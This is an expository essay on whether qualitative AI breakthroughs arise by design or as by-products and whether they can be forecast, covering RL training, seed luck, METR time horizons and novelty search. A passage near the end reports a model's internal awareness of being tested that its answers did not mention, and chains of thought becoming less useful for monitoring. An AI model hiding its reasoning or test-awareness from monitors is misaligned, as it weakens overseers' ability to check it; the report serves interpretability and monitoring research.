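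How much this kind of training can produce is disputed. It might give a model new abilities, or it might only make the model use more reliably the abilities the base model already had. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them.

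An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, chance per attempt | 30% | 95% |
| Problem B, chance per attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average with one attempt | 15.5% | 47.5% |
| Average with 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is much more reliable on problem A but no longer produces the rare line of reasoning that solved problem B. Yue and colleagues concluded that training narrowed the range of solutions a model would try. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could add new ways of reasoning. DeepSeek's own results are consistent with this. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0 per cent on AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning, but 72.6 per cent when it learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers instead.

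Wen and colleagues (2025) replied that a base model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have about a 23 per cent chance of including the right one. When Wen and colleagues also required the reasoning to be sound, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models even with many attempts. Their objection is a good one, although they used another language model to judge the reasoning, and it could have made mistakes.

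In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks. The trained model succeeded on some of these tasks where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. This is the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can add ability, at least for small models.

The findings can be reconciled. Training cannot reward a solution that the model never produces. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a group of 16 responses contains at least one success about 15 per cent of the time, which is enough to learn from. If the chance is one in a million, a success will almost never occur. But practice on easier problems can raise the chance on harder ones until the model begins to solve those too. A short course of training might therefore only make the model more reliable at what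 it could already do, while a long and varied one might enable it to solve problems it almost never solved before.

Whether the base model "already had" an ability also depends on how many attempts it is allowed. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts any base model could write any proof. With a realistic number, the answer varies. If DeepSeek's base model had the same 15.6 per cent chance on every AIME problem, it would have solved 78 per cent of them within nine attempts, the same share the trained model solved in one. Provided somebody can tell which attempt is right, that difference is a gain in reliability. If the base model would need a trillion attempts to succeed, the same kind of training would produce a qualitative difference.

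### Aims and results

The table sets out what the builders of each advance wanted and what they got.

| Advance | Aim | What came of it | Builders' explanation | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | Better translation and faster training | A design that was affordable at hundreds of times the size, for many kinds of task | More parallel calculation, and fewer steps between distant words | Designed, then put to new uses |
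| Learning from the prompt, GPT-3, 2020 | In training, predicting text; in the project, also this ability | New tasks from a few examples | Text is full of runs of similar items | A by-product that developers then pursued |
| Self-checking, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025 | Better reasoning, with rewards only for correct answers in the right format | Longer reasoning, checking and changes of approach, but also mixed languages | Rewards picked out good solutions from a base model that had seen many | Reasoning by design, its methods as by-products |

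All of these advances came from work on related problems. The builders wanted better language processing or reasoning, and their work produced more than they had aimed for. This is a weaker claim than saying that breakthroughs come by accident, but it is more useful because it suggests looking for by-products close to the measures that developers are already trying to improve.

Three famous successes are also a biased sample, because people remember the by-products that turned out to matter and forget the many that were useless. They also tend to overlook ordinary deliberate work. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gain in AI training efficiency to many small improvements that add up, and only a little to breakthroughs like the transformer. If most progress comes from such improvements, unexpected by-products account for less of it than people would conclude from the best-known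 stories.

### Luck in training

Luck probably affected who invented the transformer and when, but the advance itself does not look like a fluke. Several other groups were trying to replace step-by-step processing with parallel calculation, and attention was already a common addition to recurrent networks. If Shazeer had missed the hallway conversation that led him to join the project, somebody would probably have combined attention with parallel calculation before long.

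Training is another source of luck, because a network's parameters start at random values and it sees its examples in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. Developers usually train one model of each size, so they rarely find out how a different seed would have changed the result.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition, using 200 random seeds at each model size. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on numbers of 40 digits. At many sizes they fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As the models got larger, some seeds produced a sudden breakthrough and others a steady improvement, even though the task and data were the same.

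All-or-nothing marking could create such groups, so Zhao and colleagues also scored each model by its largest loss on any single token of an answer, and the two groups remained. This score is still rather strict, and averaging the loss over the tokens might have blurred the groups. But in an experiment on larger models, they found similar groups using an ordinary average loss.

Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers took finished models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the models on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 5 per cent of the text, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to zero. At 10 per cent, some stayed near zero while others scored 25 per cent or more.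 Above 20 per cent, every copy did about as well as guessing or better. Every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level at 10 per cent.

Random guessing scores 25 per cent on these questions, so the gap between the groups mostly reflects whether a copy had relearned how to give a valid answer, which is a modest ability. The experiment also involved repairing a damaged model, and might not reflect training from scratch. Still, the copies' total training loss formed a single smooth cluster, so a developer who watched only that number would not have noticed the split.

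In another experiment, which rule a model learned depended on luck. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions. The correct rule is to move the main auxiliary verb, which turns "The dog that can swim does bark" into "Does the dog that can swim bark?" Moving the first auxiliary verb instead gives "Can the dog that swim does bark?" The training questions fitted both rules. Models with more layers were more consistent, but not always correct. Most six-layer models applied the correct rule every time, though some never did. Three-layer models scored about 70 per cent and mostly followed neither rule consistently.

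If researchers train only one model per size, a smooth rise in the chance of success can look like a sudden jump. Suppose a successful model scores 90 per cent and a failed one 5 per cent, and the chance of success rises evenly over five sizes. The scores could then jump from 5 to 90 per cent between one size and the next.

| Size | Chance of success | Average over many seeds | What a single run shows |
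|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% or 90% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% or 90% |
| 3 | 50% | 47.5% | 5% or 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 64.5% | 5% or 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81.5% | 5% or 90% |

The average rises by 17 points each time, but no single run scores close to the average. If many developers each trained one model of every size, about 57 per cent of them would see a single jump from 5 to 90, though not all at the same size. Another 41 per cent would find the ability at one size and then fail to find it at a larger one.

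The disputed jumps in ability that Wei and colleagues reported could therefore be real in each model, while the sizes at which they appeared were partly luck. Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change in the chance that a training run would succeed. Highly successful models for addition first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, and models with only one layer failed however wide they were. Most seeds succeeded only at sizes well above this threshold, so a developer with one run per size would probably have overestimated it.

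Developers can offset this kind of luck by training more models. If each model has a 10 per cent chance of success, training 22 gives a 90 per cent chance that at least one works. Training the largest models that many times is far too expensive, so nobody can say how much luck affected when a model like GPT-3 acquired any particular ability.

### Groups of agents

A qualitative advance might also come from the way many AI agents interact, without any change in the agents. Genewein and colleagues describe such groups as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Agents might form fully automated companies in which each does the work it does best, or trade in markets where auctions and prices direct effort to where it is worth most. A superintelligence that arose in such a market would be a by-product in the sense already described.

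Human groups gain from working in parallel and from having members who know different things. Specialisation also frees time. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food, even if he had every earlier physics book. An AI group could have less bureaucracy than a human one, because a chief executive that could hold any number of conversations at once would not need layers of managers.

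Most of the existing evidence is for the benefits of parallel work. Genewein and colleagues report that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial. Developers typically give copies of one general model different instructions, and the gains often come from having many copies work at the same time. They say it is an open question whether a group of near-identical models can do something that its members could not do separately. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem show how much a large group can achieve, but OpenAI assembled them for that purpose, so they are not an example of an unplanned advance.

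If each of 100 copies of a model has an independent 1 per cent chance of finding a proof, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. But if the proof needs an idea that the model would never produce, another 10,000 copies working separately will not find it. The copies would need to produce the idea together, for example because one copy's partial result prompts another to try something new. Developers could test for this by giving the same problems and the same amount of computation to a group of agents that can communicate and a group that cannot. If only the communicating group solved some of the problems, and the other group still failed on them with far more attempts, the interaction would have produced a new ability.

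## Whether a breakthrough can be recognised before it appears

Developers and governments can prepare for a breakthrough in AI only if they can foresee something about it. They might foresee the new idea itself, that a breakthrough is getting close, what it will let machines do, or roughly when it will arrive. A well-known philosophical argument shows that nobody can predict the content of a new idea. The argument does not rule out the other three predictions, though it is easy to read it that way.

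### Inventing the wheel by predicting it

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly affects history and nobody can predict that growth by scientific methods. To show that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable in this way, he argued that no predictor, human or machine, can work out its own future results before it reaches them, since working out tomorrow's discovery today would mean making it today.

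Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, gave the argument its best-known example in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done it. Set out in steps, the argument is:

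1. To predict an invention in full, a forecaster has to say what it is.
2. Saying what it is requires the new concept behind it.
3. Anyone who has that concept has already made the invention.
4. So nobody can predict an invention in full before someone makes it.

The third step is the weak one. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nine years before Enrico Fermi's team started the first working pile, and he did not know whether any element could sustain one. Advances in AI are often more like the pile than the wheel. Attention and parallel calculation were both familiar before 2017, but nobody knew how well a combination of them would work at several hundred times the size. An experiment could show this without any new concept.

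The argument also allows people to predict an invention's effects without knowing its design. A Stone Age forecaster could have said that people would one day move loads too heavy to carry, without describing the wheel. In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would fool an average questioner at least 30 per cent of the time in a five-minute conversation, though he did not know what the program would look like. Language models reached that rate roughly two decades later than he predicted.

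It can also be possible to predict when an advance will come without knowing what it will be. Someone with a hundred keys, one of which fits the lock, doesn't know which one it is, but at one key a minute they will have the door open within 100 minutes, and after 90 failures they know that at most ten minutes remain. Popper and MacIntyre's argument is therefore correct but fairly narrow. Whether anyone can foresee an advance depends on what kind of search produces it and on what the searchers can measure along the way.

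### Smoke without an alarm

Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people will not agree that human-level AI is near until it has practically arrived. The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where groups of three students were answering a questionnaire. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, compared with only 10 per cent for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

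Yudkowsky argues that people hesitate to act on warning signs because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He thinks progress in AI produces only signs like the smoke, because people will always be able to make a respectable case that the latest result means little.

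The essay also gives historical reasons to distrust experts' sense that something is far off. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky thinks "fifty years" often means that the speaker cannot see how to do it, which feels the same whether the wait is fifty years or two. The date of a breakthrough also depends on the people who know most, and nearly everyone who forecasts it knows less than they do.

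These cases are memorable because the experts were wrong. Yudkowsky accepts that people also said flight was decades away when it really was, so the history shows only that such statements are weak evidence. His other evidence is similarly mixed. At a conference, he asked a panel of leading researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them said that programs would not reach 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky notes that a new result soon reached 70 per cent. The prediction only just held, since models reached about 90 per cent later in 2019.

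A survey of 352 researchers asked some of them when machines would be able to do every occupation, and others when machines would be able to do every "task". The first group's combined forecast gave an even chance within 121 years, and the second group's gave an even chance within 44. One reader replied that the first group had just answered questions about a series of increasingly difficult occupations, and might have felt obliged to give a later date for all occupations. If so, their answers were consistent rather than thoughtless, but a forecast that changes by 77 years with the order and wording of the questions is not much use for planning.

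Another reader compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 appears. A forecaster who says "20 more" every time has made no mistake, since nothing signals that the 1 is coming. The forecaster can still say that there is a 95 per cent chance of a 1 within the next 59 rolls.

Researchers can often test an idea on a small scale first, which can give them advance warning of a breakthrough. This is impossible with rolling dice, where success comes without warning, and with trying a set of keys in a lock, where the only warning is that each failure leaves fewer keys to try.

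### Gains that grow with size

Small tests can understate a scale-dependent gain, an improvement whose benefit grows with the compute spent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was a gain of this kind. They trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million, then compared how much compute each design needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer at a weak level of performance and 29 times as much at a stronger level. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute developers used in 2017 gave a factor of about 77.

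The pattern follows from two curves. Gundlach and colleagues took a loss of 1.9 as the floor that no model could get below, and found that the rest of the loss fell with compute *C* as

loss above the floor = *A* × *C*^(−*α*),

where *α* was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's advantage grows roughly as *C*^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or *C*^0.28, where *C* is the LSTM's compute. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 3.6, which is close to the difference between 7.9 and 29. If the curves also held for much smaller amounts, they would cross at around 10¹³ operations, about a hundredth of a second's work for a modern chip. Below that, the LSTM would have looked like the better design.

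Extrapolating upwards is risky too, because a small error in *α* matters more the further the curve runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all the improvements they considered had made training 3,360 times as efficient at 2023 compute levels. When they raised or lowered the gap between the two values of *α* by a quarter, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. The 77-fold figure comes from a shorter extrapolation, and earlier estimates of the same transition were 60-fold and 20- to 50-fold. But researchers have spent years learning how to train transformers well at every size and far less time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the difference between the two.

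A sharper example is how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Researchers at OpenAI published a rule for this in 2020, and in 2022 a DeepMind team showed that it gave large models too little text. Gundlach and colleagues assume that DeepMind's rule is correct and derive a formula for how much extra compute the old rule requires. By that formula, the old rule required almost no extra compute at 10¹⁹ operations, but 3.7 times as much compute as the newer rule at 1.3 × 10²² and about 7 times as much at 10²³. Anyone who compared the rules at 10¹⁹ would have thought they were equally good.

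Small tests are fairly reliable for ordinary refinements, which make up most improvements. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four changes that developers had made to the transformer since 2017, its curve kept almost the same slope, so a small test would have given roughly the right answer. Small tests are least reliable for the rare changes that matter most. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a design might even do worse than its rivals at every size tried so far but better at untried sizes. Barron and colleagues similarly suggest that a new kind of nervous system might add no ability at first.

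Still, the transformer's advantage was visible early to anyone who compared models of more than one size. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. A team that asked the right question could have measured the two slopes that year, although some of the knowledge needed for a fair comparison came later. The team would have learned from the slopes that transformers would pull ahead, but not that a large transformer could learn a task from examples in its prompt.

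### Abilities found after release

Sometimes a model already has an ability that nobody has found. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already released to customers. It answered 17.7 per cent of one set of arithmetic word problems correctly. They then added "Let's think step by step" before the model's answer, let it write out its reasoning, and used a second prompt to extract the final number. Accuracy rose to 78.7 per cent, and on a harder set it rose from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent.

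The model's parameters did not change, and the prompt contained no solved examples. The wording of the extra sentence mattered, since adding "It's a beautiful day" made the model slightly less accurate. OpenAI's customers had already been using a model that could solve most of these problems, although a standard test would have shown it failing more than four-fifths of them.

This late recognition differs from the transformer's. More compute would not have revealed the ability any sooner, and the experiment that did reveal it was cheap enough for almost anyone to run. A poor score shows only that a model fails when people ask in a particular way, and it might succeed if they asked differently. This also makes breakthroughs harder to date, because the first model with an ability may have been built before anyone discovered the ability.

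### Forecasting an ability by name

Forecasters do better once they know which ability to look for. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) used small models to predict when larger ones would start to succeed at a task. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, lets a model succeed at a smaller size, and more examples lower that size further. Snell and colleagues measured how this size changed with the number of examples, then extrapolated to the case with no fine-tuning, where the small models were still guessing. In some cases they could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute as the small ones.

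Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grows about 4.1-fold a year, so a fourfold increase gives about a year's warning. OpenAI had already forecast across a larger increase, predicting GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models that used as little as a thousandth of its compute (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023).

Such successes may be the exception. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable line in only 39 per cent of the cases they examined, and that minor changes to an experiment could alter the pattern completely. Zhao and colleagues also found differences between random seeds, so a forecaster with only one small model of each size might be extrapolating from chance results.

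A more basic limit is that someone has to choose the task. Snell and colleagues could fine-tune a model on mathematics problems because people already knew what those were and had collected thousands, but nobody can collect examples of an ability that nobody has thought of. MacIntyre's argument applies fully here, but only to abilities that need a new concept to describe them. Most of the abilities that have surprised people in language models, such as arithmetic or working through a problem in steps, already had ordinary names.

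### The length of tasks

A forecaster can avoid naming an ability by following a broad measure instead. The best known comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which it is likely to succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

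chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls off. If *β* were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour ones.

Although the horizon curve is smooth, models nearly always succeed or nearly always fail at many individual tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A rising horizon therefore does not indicate which tasks a model will master next.

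The trend has been steady enough to use. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), horizons had doubled about every 196 days over the whole period it measured, and replacing the set of tasks with a larger one barely changed the figure. The pace has since increased. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which means horizons grow tenfold in a year rather than 3.6-fold as at the older rate. Public models' horizons had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

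A forecast by Ajeya Cotra shows both that the trend is useful and that forecasts based on it are hard to check. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. Within weeks METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already looked much too low. By November the 27-hour figure was close to her original forecast, but METR had changed the tasks in between, so the two numbers may not measure quite the same thing.

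Each measurement is very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than 12, because few of the tasks were still too hard for it. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Switching from the older growth rate to the newer one changes the horizon by a factor of only 2.8 after a year, so a forecaster would have needed several new models, not just one, to show that the trend had changed.

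Reanalyses suggest that the slope of the trend is more reliable than the individual numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A sudden rise on the chart may occur because the tasks in that range differ little in difficulty.

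METR's tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, unlike much real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At 80 per cent reliability, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam had to convert scores from another index. However, METR also reports that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

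Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that call for judgement and found that models were improving on these too, though they remain well behind on some. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. That result is more informative than the 27-hour figure for judging whether a machine can choose its own research directions. But such work is much harder to score, which is why METR's measurements are becoming less certain as models become more capable.

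Outsiders also see only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. This is a recent example of Yudkowsky's point that the few people working on an advance are best placed to see it coming. Even these insiders were unsure, since METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

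### Looking inside

A change inside a model might be visible before it affects the model's answers. The best evidence comes from small networks that learned modular arithmetic, where the general method was forming while scores on new problems stayed low. But Nanda and colleagues could track its growth only because they had first worked out the method by analysing a fully trained network. A developer watching for something unfamiliar would have no finished example to study.

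The leading laboratories have largely stopped expecting to explain completely how their models work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now focuses on safety work that should be useful immediately or within about 18 months, including monitors of a model's internal activity.

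Models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they are doing, so an observer who relied on it might miss a new ability that a model used only internally. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's.

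The most promising tools translate internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description. A description scores well only if it preserves enough information for the reconstruction. Using the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model's internal activity reflected an awareness of being tested that its answers did not mention. The method has an advantage over a test for one particular ability because nobody had to specify that idea in advance. Anthropic now builds monitors on tools like these, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

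The translation still has to use existing words. If a model formed a concept that people lacked, the description could only approximate it, and the reconstruction might be poor. Persistent failure to reconstruct a pattern could be a useful warning that it contained something new, although a fault in the translator would cause the same failure.

Even a perfect translator could give warning only about a model that already exists. It might detect an ability weeks before training ends, or find one that users had overlooked, as Kojima and colleagues did by changing the prompt. Examining an LSTM with it could not have revealed the transformer. The earliest evidence about a new architecture would come from small versions of it, and developers would need to test several sizes to see whether its advantage grew with scale.

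## Searching for a qualitative advance on purpose

If many past advances were by-products of work on related problems, aiming directly for a machine that differs in kind may not be the best way to get one. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that ambitious goals often mislead the people who pursue them. Even so, many developers aim for particular abilities that today's models lack, and some now use AI systems to search for better designs.

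### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley think that on many hard problems, a search that keeps only what brings it closer to the goal will throw away the steps that lead there, because at first those steps look useless or even harmful. A finger trap is a simple example. It is a woven tube that tightens when someone pulls their fingers apart, so to get free they first have to push their fingers together, which looks like a step in the wrong direction.

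They tested the idea on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steers each robot, using sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of 250 networks, copies the high-scoring ones with random changes, and lets them gradually become more complex. In the goal-directed version, a robot scores more the closer it is to the goal when time runs out. The alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal:

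1. Run each robot through the maze and record where it stops.
2. Find the 15 nearest stopping points among the current population and an archive of earlier robots.
3. Average the squared distances to those points. This is the robot's novelty score.
4. Add the robot to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Copy and vary the networks with the highest scores, and repeat.

In symbols, the score of a robot *x* is

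*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, *μ*ᵢ),

where *μ*₁ to *μ*ₖ are its nearest neighbours and *k* is 15. A robot that stops in a crowded dead end, two units from each neighbour, scores 4. One that stops in an unvisited corner, 30 units from each neighbour, scores 900, even if the corner is further from the goal. Once robots have filled the places that are easy to reach, only those that can get round obstacles score well. The researchers still check whether each robot has reached the goal, since otherwise they would not know when to stop.

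The table gives the number of runs that solved each maze.

| Maze | Goal-directed search | Novelty search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, a robot has to move well away from the goal before it can reach it, and rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing networks at random. Even in the medium maze, rewarding closeness took about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search.

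The result also held for two-legged robots learning to walk. Robots from novelty search travelled an average of 4.0 metres in 15 simulated seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for those from goal-directed search. More than 40 per cent of the goal-directed runs got stuck on robots that took fewer than four steps. A robot that lunges forward and falls may travel farther than one making an early attempt at stepping.

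### Choosing what counts as new

Novelty search almost stopped working when the researchers removed two of the maze's outer walls. A robot could then always end up somewhere new by wandering off in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. There are also endless ways for an AI system to be new but useless, and nothing limits them as the outer walls limited the robot.

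The method also depends on a measure of novelty that people choose. In a maze, recording where a robot stops works well because the goal is a place. When Lehman and Stanley recorded only the robot's distance from the goal, so that robots on opposite sides of it could count as identical, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. The measure did not have to be precise, however. Dividing the maze into just 16 squares made the search about three times slower, but it still worked.

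Anyone can see which differences matter in a maze, but nobody has a comparable way to tell an AI design with a new kind of ability from one that is merely odd. The experiments are good evidence that a sensible-looking goal can mislead a search, but much weaker evidence that ignoring the goal would help AI developers. Lehman and Stanley themselves deny that novelty search is simply better, and suggest using it to find rough solutions that a goal-directed search can then improve.

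A language model can also choose what to explore. *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the company Induction Labs trained a model on experience the model had discovered for itself, and that this model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test involving computer terminals. One test is not enough to show that the model gained a new kind of ability.

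### Aiming at a missing piece

A goal misleads a search only when measured progress toward it leads away from a solution. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing a nearer goal, such as a specific ability that current models lack. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the present method is not enough for human-level AI. Their list of missing pieces includes nearly unlimited context, continual learning, and reliable decisions in environments that respond to the system's actions.

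They class work on these pieces as evolutions of the present method, and note that large research communities are pursuing it with the most advanced models. Paradigm shifts are harder to plan. Those they mention include analogue computing and networks whose units send brief pulses, as brain cells do. They expect researchers to turn to such ideas mainly after improvements to the present method reach a limit.

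The boundary between a paradigm shift and the evolution of current systems is not always clear. Genewein and colleagues list explicit world models among the possible paradigm shifts, but discuss learned internal world models as part of the evolution of current systems. A project that starts by developing current systems can therefore end in a paradigm shift without anyone deciding to change direction.

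Continual learning is difficult because training a network on a new task tends to overwrite what it learned before. In 2017 a DeepMind team led by James Kirkpatrick proposed making important parameters harder to change. Training then minimises

new-task loss + *λ* Σ *F*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ\*)²,

where *θ*ᵢ\* is the value a parameter had after the old task, *F*ᵢ is its importance to that task, and *λ* sets the strength of the protection. Suppose a parameter was 0 after the old task and the new task's loss is (*θ* − 1)², which is lowest at 1. With *λ* = 1 and an importance of 0.1, the parameter moves to 0.91. With an importance of 9, it moves only to 0.1. The method protects old skills, but each protected parameter leaves less room for new ones.

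Researchers are still working on this trade-off. Leiphone's *强化学习大本营新作* (2026) reports that a University of Alberta team has proposed FAME, a framework that expresses continual reinforcement learning as a problem with a mathematical solution.

A world model predicts what will happen after each possible action, so a system can try out plans before acting. DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, learned such a model for chess, Go and shogi without being told how moves change the board, and played at least as well as AlphaZero, which had the rules. MuZero is a good example of an advance made by design, because the team set out to build a system that didn't need to be given the rules.

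A robot's world model can fail when the lighting changes or an object is lighter than expected. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a method by Ying Wang, Oumayma Bounou, Yann LeCun and Mengye Ren at New York University that lets the model adjust to such mismatches during planning. The method addresses two of the missing pieces at once, although adjusting to a lighter object requires much less learning than taking up a new profession.

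If one of these programmes fully succeeded, the result might well pass the learning test, but in 2026 Genewein and colleagues still listed continual learning among the things that were missing.

### AI systems that search for designs

AI systems can now test far more ideas than a human team could. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically, and builds on the best ones. Genewein and colleagues credit it with faster matrix multiplication and improved chip circuits. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. The previous best method, from 1969, needed 49.

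The saving repeats each time a program splits a large table into blocks, and those blocks into smaller ones, so the number of multiplications grows as about *n*²·⁷⁹² instead of *n*²·⁸⁰⁷. Tables a million numbers wide, which take ten rounds of splitting, need about 19 per cent fewer multiplications. Mathematicians already knew methods with much lower exponents, but those are faster only for impractically large tables.

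Other systems search for new architectures. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, which looked for better forms of linear attention. A model with linear attention keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it as it reads, instead of comparing each word with all earlier ones. ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, a human design that updates its memory by correcting errors in the memory's predictions.

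One part of ASI-Arch proposes a design and writes the code, another trains the model, and a third analyses the result for the next round. The system ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs passed its tests against DeltaNet. It tried about 150 of them at 340 million parameters, where 105 beat the existing designs. Xu and colleagues then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The best raised average accuracy on 14 tests from 51.04 to 52.01 per cent, a gain of 0.97 points, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2, a strong human design.

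Xu and colleagues accurately describe the gain as nearly three times Mamba2's, but this comparison makes a gain of less than one percentage point sound large. Another of the five finalists gained only 0.07 points. All five trained more slowly than DeltaNet and needed at least 42 per cent more memory.

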